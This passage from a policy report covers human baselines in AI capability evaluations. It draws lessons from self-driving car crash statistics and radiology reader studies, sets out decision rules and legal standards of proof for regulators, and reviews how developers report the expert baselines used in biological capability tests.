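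The new regulation treats the competent driver as a general concept and does not require manufacturers to use particular reaction times. Draft guidance summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have each manufacturer explain how it determined and applied the concept. Manufacturers could use a reference driver, a set of behaviours or both, with neither presumed better. The drafters expected to submit a further version in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

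This avoids writing another doubtful driver model into law. It also leaves the hardest judgement, choosing the reference driver, to the manufacturer. That choice can determine the result, and each national authority has to work out whether it was fair.

### Comparing driverless cars with human crash rates

Once cars are on the road, researchers can count their crashes. The largest body of published evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at the company published a peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The Department for Transport cites the paper's main finding, that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers.

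That is roughly 0.04 such crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 0.23 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is based on only about two crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 13 over the same distance. If the human rate were known exactly, random variation in Waymo's crash count would still give a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 98% for the reduction. Crashes with injuries of any severity are more common, so their rates can be estimated more precisely. For collisions between vehicles at junctions, Kusano and colleagues report 96% fewer crashes with any reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

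Kusano and colleagues adjusted the human crash figures to make them comparable with Waymo's. They excluded motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, because almost all of Waymo's driverless miles were on city streets. They also matched the cities and types of vehicle.

Under-reporting is harder to handle because a company has to report its driverless cars' crashes to the federal government, while people often settle minor ones without calling the police. America's road safety agency estimates that police records miss 32% of crashes with injuries and 60% of those with only damage. Kusano and colleagues correct the human rate for injury crashes of any severity by dividing it by 0.68, the share that police do record. Without this correction, the 96% reduction at junctions would be 94%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. But a car that looked 20% better than people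 with the correction would look 18% worse without it.

The Department also cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Claims don't depend on police records, so they are a useful check. But Waymo supplied its own data for both studies, and neither shows how another company's cars will perform.

None of this answers the question in the British Act, because the human rates include careless and impaired drivers. Suppose, for illustration, that these drivers cause 30% of crashes over very few miles. Excluding them would lower the human crash rate by 30%. A car that crashes 20% less often than the average driver would then crash 14% more often than careful drivers, while Waymo's 85% reduction would shrink only to about 79%. The draft principles call for data on unimpaired, undistracted drivers who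 obey the rules, but crash records rarely show how many miles such people drive.

How far "careful" goes also matters. The Department reports that human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in Britain in 2020. If a careful driver were someone who never made an error, the benchmark would fall by 88%, and a fleet with 85% fewer crashes than average would fail. (British collisions of all kinds and serious American ones aren't really comparable, so this only illustrates the range.)

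Deaths are too rare to compare death rates over 56.7 million miles. At one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a round figure near the American death rate, human drivers would have a better than even chance of covering that distance without one. A fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below theirs.

### Reading the same X-rays with and without software

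Medical regulators often ask whether clinicians do better with the software than without it. The usual method is the *multi-reader, multi-case study*, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes in its 2022 guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images. A sample of clinicians who resemble the intended users reads a sample of patients' images, and every clinician reads every image with and without the software. Some studies put weeks between the two readings so that clinicians forget the images. In others, each clinician commits to an answer before seeing the software's marks.

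The point of having many readers and many cases is to support a claim about clinicians and patients who weren't in the study. If *J* readers each read *K* cases both ways, the variance of their average gain from the software is approximately

*r*²/*J* + *c*²/*K* + *e*²/(*JK*)

where *r* is how much the gain varies between readers, *c* is how much it varies between cases, and *e* is the remaining inconsistency in single readings. Suppose these are 10, 40 and 60 percentage points, with 24 readers and 200 cases. The standard error is then 3.6 points. Treating all 4,800 pairs of readings as independent would give only about 1 point, and even unlimited X-rays would leave about 2 points of error from the choice of readers.

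The FDA used a study of this size when it authorized OsteoDetect, software that marks possible fractures on X-rays of adults' wrists, in May 2018. Twenty-four clinicians read 200 cases with and without the software. The main endpoint was the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a reader is more suspicious of a randomly chosen broken wrist than of a randomly chosen intact one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect reader would score 1.

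| Measure | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.840 | 0.889 |
| Broken wrists detected | 74.7% | 80.3% |
| Intact wrists correctly cleared | 88.9% | 91.4% |

The AUC rose by 0.049, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.019 to 0.080. The study tested for superiority, so the margin was zero and the result passed clearly. A regulator that required a gain of at least 0.02 would have had to reject it, because the lower end of the interval was just below that threshold.

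The figures in the other two rows are less certain than they look. The FDA's summary gives an interval of 72.8% to 76.5% for fractures detected without the software. That is almost exactly as wide as the interval would be if some 2,100 readings of broken wrists were independent, but the readings came from 24 people who read images of fewer than 100 broken wrists. The field has a standard method, but it is worth checking which figures use it.

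The FDA also had results for the software alone. On a separate set of 1,000 X-rays, the software's AUC was about 0.965, well above that of the clinicians using it. Part of the difference may come from the different images. But the gap resembles the one in the biology trial, where novices with AI scored far below the strongest model working alone, and it is a good reason to test people using the software as well as the software alone.

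These studies predicted clinical results poorly, at least for one older product. American radiologists widely adopted computer-aided detection for mammograms after the FDA approved it in 1998. Lehman and colleagues (2015) later compared more than 600,000 screening mammograms read with and without such software in ordinary practice. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it, with nearly the same rate of false positives. The comparison was not randomized, so the radiologists' patients or habits may have differed between the groups. Still, any benefit large enough to justify the software should probably have shown up.

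Reader studies may not predict how well software works in the clinic. They include a much higher proportion of disease than a clinic sees, and mistakes harm no patients. Participants may also pay more or less attention to the software's marks than they would at the end of a long shift. Average performance can improve even when the software makes some readers worse. Comparing clinicians with their own unaided performance also does not show whether that performance was good enough, an objection also raised against using average drivers as the benchmark for automated vehicles.

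### What general-purpose AI can borrow

Cars and image-reading software suit human comparisons in ways that general-purpose AI mostly doesn't.

| | Self-driving cars | Image-reading software | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Driving, within set limits of place and conditions | One finding on one kind of image | Nearly anything a user asks for |
| **Outcome** | Crashes, visible at once | A later scan, biopsy or expert panel can confirm the diagnosis | Often unclear; misuse may stay hidden |
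| **Product** | Changes with updates | Fairly stable; makers can agree some changes with the FDA in advance | New models and tools within months |
| **Past human data** | Decades of crash records | Years of stored images with known diagnoses | Little for most tasks |
| **Monitoring** | Crashes per mile | Fault reports, though usage is often unknown | Developers can see some use, but not what follows from it |

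The practice that transfers most easily to AI evaluations is describing the person in the comparison by what they lack. The draft British principles specify drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, and it would be easy to check in a study that drivers are unimpaired. A company could define a "novice" just as briefly, as someone with no laboratory training, no expert friend to ask and no access to AI models released after a certain date.

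The test by Olleja and colleagues would also work well for AI evaluations. AI evaluators often estimate human performance instead of measuring it, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it gave figures of 14 and 20 hours for the same simulated cyberattack. Nobody should base a legal duty on such an estimate before comparing it with how real people perform, and the driving study suggests that even a modest sample can reveal a bad estimate. Evaluators could start with tasks short enough that timing people on them is inexpensive.

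The crossed design, in which each person does every task both with and without AI, is harder to use in AI capability evaluations. A radiologist can forget one wrist image among 200, but someone who has spent two days solving a programming problem will remember the solution a month later. Evaluators could instead give each professional half of the tasks with AI and half without it, and swap the halves between people. Nobody then repeats a task, and the analysis can still separate variation between people from variation between tasks. This approach is better suited to skilled workers doing familiar jobs than to novices, who are still learning as they go.

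Limits on use can be applied only partly to general-purpose AI models. A regulator can authorize a driverless taxi for certain streets and check where it goes. Similarly, a developer can offer a general-purpose model for one purpose, such as summarizing patient notes, and a hospital can then compare it with the staff who do that work. But no one can enforce such limits on a model that anyone can download, and even a hosted model may answer questions its developer meant to exclude.

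Monitoring after approval, which regulators use for vehicles, works least well for the most serious AI risks. Britain's transport secretary will have to report every year on how self-driving vehicles perform, and a few million miles of ordinary driving will reveal many faults before they kill anyone. Similar records could show whether an AI system makes more mistakes than people in handling insurance claims or customer complaints, provided someone counts the cases as well as the errors. Such records can't do the same for biological misuse. The European Commission can withdraw a model after its release, but it would have no minor versions of a mass-casualty attack to count when deciding whether to do so, and people preparing an attack won't report it.

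## How much reliability each kind of regulatory decision needs

When harms are too rare or too well hidden to count, a regulator has to act on evidence of what a model can do. How good that evidence must be depends on the action. A study can easily be strong enough to justify asking a developer for another test, which might take a few weeks' work, but much too weak to justify withdrawing a model that millions of people use. Withdrawal would disrupt all of them, possibly without any benefit.

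### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Suppose a false alarm costs *F*, a miss costs *M*, and *p* is the probability that a model has crossed the threshold. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, because it is a mistake only if the model has not crossed. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is therefore the better choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should act whenever the probability is above 1/21, or about 5%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should act when the probability is above 50%.

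Any fixed standard of confidence implies a ratio between how bad a miss is and how bad a false alarm is, even if nobody chose that ratio. Requiring a developer to be 95% sure that its model is below a threshold makes sense if failing to catch a model above the threshold is 19 times as bad as wrongly flagging one below it. Requiring a regulator to be 95% sure that the model is above the threshold reverses that ratio, which would be hard to defend for safeguards against mass casualties.

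In this rule, *p* is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, not a study's *p*-value, and it depends partly on what evaluators had reason to believe beforehand. If they initially put *p* at 10% and then get a result that is four times as likely from a model that has crossed the threshold as from one that has not, *p* rises to about 31%.

Nobody knows the harm from missing a biological threat to within a factor of ten. If a miss is somewhere between 2 and 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the trigger is somewhere between 33% and 0.5%. The rule is still useful because people have to argue openly about how bad each error is, instead of through their choice of significance level. The rule also assumes that acting prevents all of the harm. If safeguards would stop only half of it, the 5% trigger rises to about 9%.

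### One score and five decisions

In the invented comparison used earlier, ten experts averaged 39 and the standard error of the model's lead was 5.3 points. Suppose a policy sets its threshold at the average expert. If a new model scores 34, someone who began with no view either way should think there is about a 19% chance that it is really better than the average expert. If it scores 48, the chance is about 94%. The cost ratios in the table are also invented.

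| Decision | Assumed costs | Act if the probability is | After a score of 34 (19%) | After a score of 48 (94%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order more tests | A miss is 99 times as bad | Above 1% | Yes | Yes |
| Require safeguards | A miss is 20 times as bad | Above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Clear for release without them | A miss is 20 times as bad | Below 5% | No | No |
| Withdraw the model | Equally bad | Above 50% | No | Yes |
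| Impose a fine | A false alarm is 19 times as bad | Above 95% | No | No |

A developer could truthfully announce that the model that scored 34 points did worse than the average expert. The same result would be much too weak to support a fine, but it would still justify more tests and safeguards, since a one-in-five chance is far too high when a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

More testing is worth paying for only if the result could change the decision. If the developer adds safeguards after a score of 34, there is an 81% chance that they are unnecessary. If unnecessary safeguards cost €10 million, a perfect test would be worth up to €8.1 million, and a real test somewhat less. If the chance that safeguards were needed was only 0.1%, the developer would leave them out, and a perfect test would be worth only €200,000.

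### What each decision has to rest on

The EU's AI Act already requires more evidence for some heavier measures. Under *Article 90*, a scientific panel can alert the AI Office when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk. The panel has to give reasons and describe the facts. Before asking a developer to reduce a risk, the European Commission needs the "serious and substantiated concern" described earlier. Article 93 does not set that condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". This wording could let the Commission remove a model on less evidence than it needs to require a filter, which would be strange, but the EU's general principle of proportionality would probably prevent that.

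Pesticide law offers a more developed precedent. In 2013 the Commission restricted three insecticides after new studies suggested that low doses harmed bees, and two of the manufacturers, Bayer and Syngenta, sued. In its 2018 judgment, the General Court of the European Union explained that the burden of proof shifts once a product is approved. A company seeking approval must show that its product meets the conditions, while the Commission must show that an approved product no longer meets them. But the Commission needs only "solid and convincing evidence" that reasonably raises doubts, even if the science remains unsettled.

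Regulators can open a review on less reliable evidence. According to the General Court, a relatively small doubt is enough, provided it comes from relevant new knowledge and not from repetition, guesswork or politics. The Commission had relied on three studies, one of which tracked honeybees with radio tags and found that many failed to return to the hive after realistic doses. The court compared the findings with what scientists knew at the last risk assessment, so several small findings since then could add up to a concern. An AI regulator that compared each model only with its predecessor could miss a concern that built up over several models.

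No single law or guideline sets out the requirements for all five decisions. The table draws on the AI Act, European case law and the cost rule. Its last column is a judgement about what should be enough, not a statement of what any court has held.

| Decision | Claim to show | Who must show it | Worse error | Can anyone undo it? | Least evidence that should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Order more tests** | The model may have crossed a threshold | Regulator, but only as a reasoned suspicion | A miss | Yes, apart from time and cost | One relevant warning sign, or a serious gap in the developer's tests |
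| **Require safeguards** | There is a realistic chance that it has crossed | Developer under its own policy; otherwise the regulator | Usually a miss | Mostly | A sound study that leaves a crossing plausible; for a developer acting voluntarily, failure to rule it out |
| **Clear for release without extra safeguards** | The model is below the threshold | Developer | A miss | Barely, if people can download the model; partly, if it is hosted | A whole interval below the threshold, with the right people, realistic tasks and strong elicitation |
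| **Restrict or withdraw** | The risk is serious and lighter measures are not enough | Regulator | Depends on the harm and on how many people rely on the model | Partly; customers may not return | Solid evidence that independent experts have checked, even if the science is unsettled |
| **Impose a fine** | The developer broke a duty, intentionally or negligently | Regulator | A false alarm | The money, yes; the reputation, less so | Records that prove the breach; if it depends on a capability, a replicated result well clear of the threshold |

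The EU does not license models, so the developer normally makes the third decision. That decision should require more evidence than adding safeguards does, because a developer can later remove an unnecessary filter but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

It is harder to say how reliable an evaluation must be to justify withdrawing a model. If other companies offer equally capable models, withdrawing one may protect few people, while its users still lose a tool they depend on. A temporary restriction does less harm if it turns out to be a mistake, so it needs less evidence and is a reasonable first step while a better study is under way.

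A fine depends on the developer's conduct. Article 101 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and a company that followed every rule can still produce a dangerous model. Some breaches can be proved without capability evidence. When the Commission requests access to a model, it has to state the fines for refusing, and correspondence is enough to prove a refusal. If a developer's report described postgraduate students as expert virologists, recruitment records would be better proof of that than a new experiment.

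When a breach depends on a number, a single study is weak evidence. *Principles and Guidelines* cites research on the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original study, but only 34% closely matched its figures. A finding that a model helps novices is therefore likely to be more reliable than a finding that it helps them by the exact amount specified in a company's policy.

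### Competing standards of proof

Researchers disagree about how strict AI trials should be. *Principles and Guidelines* defends its *p*-value limit of 0.005 for new causal claims partly on the grounds that researchers can analyse the same data in many ways and that the results may affect deployment. It also reports that replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as those in the original studies.

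A *p*-value threshold of 0.005 is too strict for triggering safeguards, where a miss is worse than a false alarm. For someone with no prior view, a *p*-value of 0.005 corresponds to about 99.75% certainty about the direction of an effect. Waiting for that much certainty would make sense only if a false alarm were about 400 times as bad as a miss.

*Principles and Guidelines* does not require regulators to wait, however. It treats *p*-values as a continuum, labelled with terms such as "suggestive" and "very strong", and allows looser limits for direct replications and very large registered studies. Suggestive evidence could lead to more tests or temporary safeguards, while the 0.005 level would suit a fine that depended on a causal claim. *Principles and Guidelines* says the framework needs expert review and pilot testing before it informs governance.

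Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt the value of hypothesis tests here because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation. They argue that a detailed record of what participants did is more useful than a single verdict, and they say that regulators do not currently use such studies to make "go/no-go" decisions. A detailed record probably is more useful for designing safeguards. If observers see that novices succeed because of AI advice about common equipment, a developer can train its model to refuse that advice.

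But someone eventually has to approve or reject a release, and description alone can miss rare successes. For a highly determined attacker, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest starting with at least 100 people in the AI group to detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. At that rate, a group of 100 would still have no successes 37% of the time, so seeing none would not rule out a 1% success rate.

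In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) suggest that regulators require a review when the ratio of people's performance with AI to their performance without it exceeds a preset value. They consider misses worse than false alarms, so they ask for at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, instead of the customary 80%. A developer whose result is not statistically significant would have to run an equivalence test before claiming safety.

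A preset ratio is a good trigger for a review, because a developer cannot change it after seeing the results, but it is a poor basis for anything more drastic. Vaccaro and colleagues use the example of a fivefold gain, which is impossible if more than 20% of people succeed without AI, while a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 would qualify. If none of 20 people succeeds without AI and one of 20 succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as grounds for the highest level of scrutiny. Yet if the AI made no difference, the one success was equally likely to occur in either group. Adding a minimum success rate and reporting the confidence interval would fix most of these problems.

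Their error rates are also less cautious than they sound, because allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss treats the two mistakes alike. Looking for a fivefold gain also keeps studies small. With their 95% power, detecting a rise from 5% to 25% takes about 76 people per group, roughly the size of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, but detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 715.

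Developers have sometimes acted on weaker evidence than any of these proposals would require. In July 2025, OpenAI applied its High-level biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, also as a precaution. In August 2026, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical cyber level, and it paused any internal work on the model if that work did not meet stricter controls. It classified Astra as Critical less than four weeks later.

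The cost rule supports this practice when a miss would be much worse than a false alarm. A company with poor tests can never rule anything out, but for safeguards this gives it a good reason to test better, since it bears some of the burden of the resulting precautions. The practice still has drawbacks. Legitimate biologists may face unproven and unnecessary refusals, and if every new model gets the same precautionary label, the label no longer distinguishes between them. A precaution also should not count as proof that a model has crossed the threshold, especially in a case for a fine, because that would discourage developers from taking precautions.

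### How European courts would review the evidence

A developer can restrict its own model on a suspicion, but a regulator has to be able to defend its decision in court. In the Bayer case, the General Court said that judges check whether the Commission followed the procedure and stated the facts accurately, and whether it misused its powers or made a *manifest error of assessment*. To prove such an error, a company needs evidence that makes the Commission's assessment implausible, so another plausible view is not enough. The judges may not replace the Commission's assessment of complex facts with their own.

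This leaves the Commission a lot of discretion, provided it has considered everything relevant. In 2019 it classified certain powders of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. The General Court annulled the classification, holding, in the words of the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, that it did not rest on "reliable and acceptable studies". According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025), the General Court had gone too far by deciding for itself the scientific question of which density to assume for particles that clump together. But the Court of Justice upheld the annulment because the expert committee had not considered all the relevant factors when it assessed the key study.

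In an AI case, judges would therefore be unlikely to recalculate an expert average. But they might well annul a withdrawal if the Commission's experts had overlooked that the human participants lacked internet access, or that graders could tell which answers came from the model. A written explanation of how the experts handled such problems could protect a decision better than a slightly narrower confidence interval.

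Under the *precautionary principle*, a general principle of EU law, authorities can act before they know how serious a risk is. The General Court assigns scientific experts to assess the risk and political institutions to decide how much risk is unacceptable, including the "critical probability threshold" for action. The cost rule divides the work similarly. Experts estimate *p*, and accountable officials decide how bad each mistake would be, considering how severe and reversible the harm is.

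EU law also blocks an abuse of the rule. Someone who claims that a miss would be a million times as bad as a false alarm could use the formula to justify acting on a one-in-a-million chance, and therefore restricting almost any model. The General Court requires adequate scientific support for the risk and rejects both conjecture and a demand for zero risk. *The Precautionary Principle* (2019), an article about two judgments from 2002, says the courts leave institutions some discretion but review their decisions closely enough to prevent abusive reliance on precaution.

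The Commission also has to assess the consequences of both acting and not acting. On the day of the Bayer judgment, in *BASF Agro v Commission*, the General Court annulled most of the restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not done this. The General Court upheld the restrictions in the Bayer case, and the Court of Justice confirmed in 2021 that precaution justified them, according to Agence Europe's *Commission's decision to restrict use of three bee-killing neonicotinoid pesticides was justified*.

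Developers would have a chance to object before the case reached a judge. A recital that appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives them the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation. These normally include at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, though it can act sooner in an emergency. The AI Act also lets the Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase fines. EU courts give companies the benefit of the doubt in competition cases, where fines can be similarly large, and would probably do the same under the AI Act.

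### How American courts would review it

No federal agency in the United States licenses frontier AI models. If Congress created one, courts would normally review its decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires them to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how they support its choice. The road safety agency had scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, and the Court ruled that merely citing "substantial uncertainty" was not enough to justify this.

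In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court said that courts should generally defer most to an agency when it makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The Court let nuclear regulators assume, for licensing purposes, that permanently stored waste would release no radiation. An agency's forecast of what novices could do with a new model might get similar deference. But judges would decide for themselves what "expert-level" means in a statute, because *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) requires them to interpret statutes independently.

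The benzene case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), deals more directly with how much evidence a precaution needs. The workplace safety agency had cut the exposure limit for benzene from 10 parts per million to 1. The leading opinion, interpreting the agency's statute, held that the agency first had to show that workers more likely than not faced a significant risk under the old limit. The agency did not need scientific certainty, and it could err towards overprotection if reputable scientific opinion supported its assumptions.

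The agency had to prove that a significant risk was "more likely than not" to exist, but it didn't have to prove that the chance of harm was above 50%. The opinion suggested that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of death could be significant. Congress could write an AI statute the same way and avoid a 50% trigger, which is much too high if a miss is far worse than a false alarm. If the law required safeguards whenever there was a significant risk that a model had crossed a threshold, and 5% counted as significant, the agency would only have to show that the chance was probably at least 5%.

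Where the law puts the burden of proof on the applicant, an agency can refuse permission because the evidence is too weak. The Food and Drug Administration did this with flavoured e-cigarette products, whose makers had to show that allowing them would benefit public health. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected the claim that the agency had unfairly changed its evidence requirements after issuing guidance. An AI regulator could avoid much of that dispute by announcing in advance which human comparison it expects.

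California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million under SB 53, but would have to prove the violation in court, normally on the balance of probabilities. As in the EU, the dispute would mostly be about what the developer did and disclosed.

### Reliable answers about the wrong people or tasks

None of these standards helps if the study compares the wrong people. *Principles and Guidelines* calls a sound causal result on a poorly chosen measure "a credible answer to the wrong question".

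Suppose a policy concerns trained technicians, but a study tests undergraduates instead and therefore underestimates the model's effect on technicians by 10 percentage points. If the study is small and has a standard error of 5 points, its 95% confidence interval would include the correct figure only about 48% of the time. A study 25 times as large would have a standard error of 1 point and look more convincing, but its interval would almost never include the correct figure.

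The chance that a test measured the wrong thing also limits how sure anyone can be that a model is safe. Suppose 40 of 100 models have crossed a threshold. Evaluators give 70 of the models a relevant and perfectly accurate test, which catches 28 that have crossed and passes the other 42. The remaining 30 get a test with the wrong people or tasks, and all of them pass, including 12 that have crossed. Of the 72 models that pass, 12 (17%) are over the threshold, more than three times the 5% trigger. Adding participants would not reduce that 17%, because the relevant tests are already perfect. To bring it down to 5%, the share of irrelevant tests would have to fall from 30% to about 7.5%.

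Evaluators often can't measure this share because they can't ethically ask people to carry out the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether uplift on a safe substitute predicts uplift on similar tasks. In one passage they recommend a minimum correlation of 0.25, at which the substitute would account for only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the other task. In their worked example, a substitute with a similarity score of 0.78 has an 88% chance of being valid, but the same formula would give a substitute with no similarity a 68% chance. They chose these parameters only for illustration, so a regulator should not use them to clear a model.

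A mismatch between an evaluation and the threat scenario matters less when participants succeed than when they fail. If beginners complete a task with a model's help, trained technicians with the model very probably could too. That would be a reason for safeguards even under a policy about technicians, although technicians might have managed without AI. If beginners fail, the result gives little reassurance about technicians. Similarly, success on a task harder than the real one is a warning, but failure may only mean that the test was too hard. An imperfect comparison can therefore often justify more tests or safeguards, but clearing a model requires participants at least as capable as the people in the threat scenario, working on tasks no harder than those people would face.

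## Reporting, checking and renewing a human comparison

Outsiders can judge whether a study's participants resembled the people in the threat scenario only if the developer reports who took part and what they had to do. Even an accurate report goes out of date, because people get better tools and new models surpass the experts who took the test.

### What STREAM asks developers to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability, appeared in August 2025. Its writers consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Each criterion has a minimum requirement that must be met for partial credit, and most have further requirements for full credit. Five of the criteria concern baselines.

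| What the developer reports | Minimum | Usually needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| **With a human baseline** | | |
| The people | Number and qualifications; for experts, their field and their education or experience | How the developer recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Their scores | A suitable summary, such as the mean | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and differences between the human and AI tests |
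| The conditions | Time allowed and resources, such as internet access | How the developer motivated people, how long they actually spent, and any problems |
| **Without one** | | |
| The reason | A brief justification | Supporting details, such as a rough cost |
| A substitute | Another way to interpret the score | Why the substitute is valid, and its main uncertainties |

The model report itself has to include the details of a human baseline, even if another organisation collected it or published the details elsewhere. STREAM expects most valid reasons for having no baseline to be that collecting one is infeasible because of cost, law or safety, or that it would be uninformative, for instance because older models already score far above experts. As a substitute, a company can show that its model performs worse than another, or a panel of specialists can agree which scores would worry them.

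STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. It calls for adequate samples but sets no minimum number, so a developer could earn full marks for a baseline of four undergraduates who had ten minutes each and no internet access, as long as it reported those details. A careful test of sixty specialists could fail if the developer described them in one vague sentence. A high grade means that readers have the information they need to judge the baseline for themselves.

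### Three model reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out before STREAM and were among the most detailed of their time. For most tests, two analysts graded separately, then met with a third to settle disagreements, and the companies could object. (All three analysts had helped write STREAM, so an outsider might have read some criteria differently.)

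Even the best-reported tests met only about half the criteria that applied to them. Anthropic's best-reported test met at least the minimum on 11 of 23 criteria, OpenAI's on 11 of 20 and Google DeepMind's on 5 of 19. Because the companies had different gaps, a developer that copied the best practice of all three would have met at least the minimum on 16 of 23. None of the reports included an example question or specified which results would have changed its conclusions.

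Google DeepMind reported no human scores for the Virology Capabilities Test, although the other two companies did. When the researchers compared Gemini's results on six tests with published expert scores, Gemini was ahead on three and plausibly level on the other three. But the virology comparison was unfair to the human experts, because they had to identify every correct statement in a question, while Gemini had to choose only one answer.

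That difference in format can have a large effect on scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% when it had to choose one answer and 44% when it had to find all the correct ones. Experts averaged about 22%, so o3's lead over them falls from about 37 points to 22 in the harder format. The easier format also hid o3's improvement over the older o1, which scored 59% on it too but only 35% on the harder one. A developer that disclosed how the human and AI tests differed, as STREAM calls for, would have let readers see the problem.

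### One system card from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. Its reporting varies across three biological tests. The table applies the baseline criteria to what Anthropic reported about each test.

| STREAM asks for | Virology Capabilities Test | RNA task | Gene-therapy task |
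|---|---|---|---|
| The people | Experts; no number, field or recruitment | 57 people working on machine learning in biology; no education or experience | None |
| Their scores | Mean of 22.1%; no uncertainty | Percentiles and the top score; no stated uncertainty | – |
| The conditions | Not given | Two to three hours; tools and incentives not given | – |
| Reason for no baseline | – | – | Only that none is available |
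| Substitute | – | – | An existing AI model of proteins |

For the virology test, only the human score meets STREAM's minimum. Anthropic refers readers to its earlier system cards for details, a practice STREAM does not accept. Anthropic had also changed the software that runs the test. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% with the old software, but they scored 55% and 59% with the new version. The change barely affects the comparison with virologists, because Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, far above their 22.1%. But it would have changed the result of a rule that depended on which model was ahead.

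The RNA task has a larger expert sample than most, but its baseline is hard to interpret. Dyno Therapeutics, which supplied the task, has collected results since 2018. The first participants had no chatbots, but later ones might have used them, so readers cannot tell whether the baseline represents people working alone. Anthropic calls the participants "human candidates" at one point, which suggests that some were applying for jobs. That would explain why they tried hard, but Anthropic does not describe their incentives.

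Anthropic considers a result notable if the model's mean score beats the 75th percentile of the participants. With 57 participants, a 95% confidence interval for that percentile runs from roughly the 36th-lowest to the 50th-lowest score. The model had eight attempts, and one of them outscored the best participant at prediction, but Anthropic sensibly based its benchmark on the mean of the eight.

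In one table, Anthropic says the comparison for the gene-therapy task is with "public tools and expert baselines", but in a later caption it says that no human baseline exists. An outside checker would probably have caught this inconsistency in an afternoon.

### What an auditor can check

Some details of a biological test could help an attacker. STREAM proposes that developers leave these details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. The statement is most useful if it specifies what the body examined, because "we reviewed the baseline" could mean anything from reading a summary to re-marking every answer.

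An auditor can easily rerun the model if the developer has kept the right version. Participants in Anthropic's human-run tests generally used an earlier version with its safeguards removed, so testing the version on sale would not reproduce those results. The auditor can also have new graders mark the old answers and recalculate the statistics. But the original participants can't sit the same test again, and recruiting new ones may cost as much as the original study. The developer therefore needs to keep anonymised answers, time logs, grading sheets and recruitment records.

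Checking a sample of those records takes little work. If six of 57 participants lacked the stated qualifications, an auditor who checked 20 files at random would have a 94% chance of finding at least one of them. An auditor cannot tell from the files how hard participants tried, although answers submitted after a few seconds would suggest little effort.

Sometimes an outside organization holds the confidential material. Dyno graded the RNA and gene-therapy tasks against unpublished laboratory measurements, which keeps the answers out of training data. An auditor working for Anthropic would probably need Dyno's permission to see the measurements.

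A developer that pays for its own baseline can benefit from an error in either direction. Strong human participants make its model look less capable, which can help it avoid safeguards, while weak participants can help it sell the model as a substitute for specialists. The developer's power to stop a study early or withhold the results is a bigger problem than its funding of the study. It can give up that power by registering the study with an auditor before the study starts and agreeing to publish the results regardless of the outcome.

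### Audit laws and embedded evaluators

Under Illinois SB 315, annual audits of AI developers begin in 2028. If the auditors check only that a company followed its own framework, a badly chosen human baseline could pass every year. An annual schedule suits baselines better than models, because one expert average can serve for many releases, while Anthropic released at least two models in September 2026 alone.

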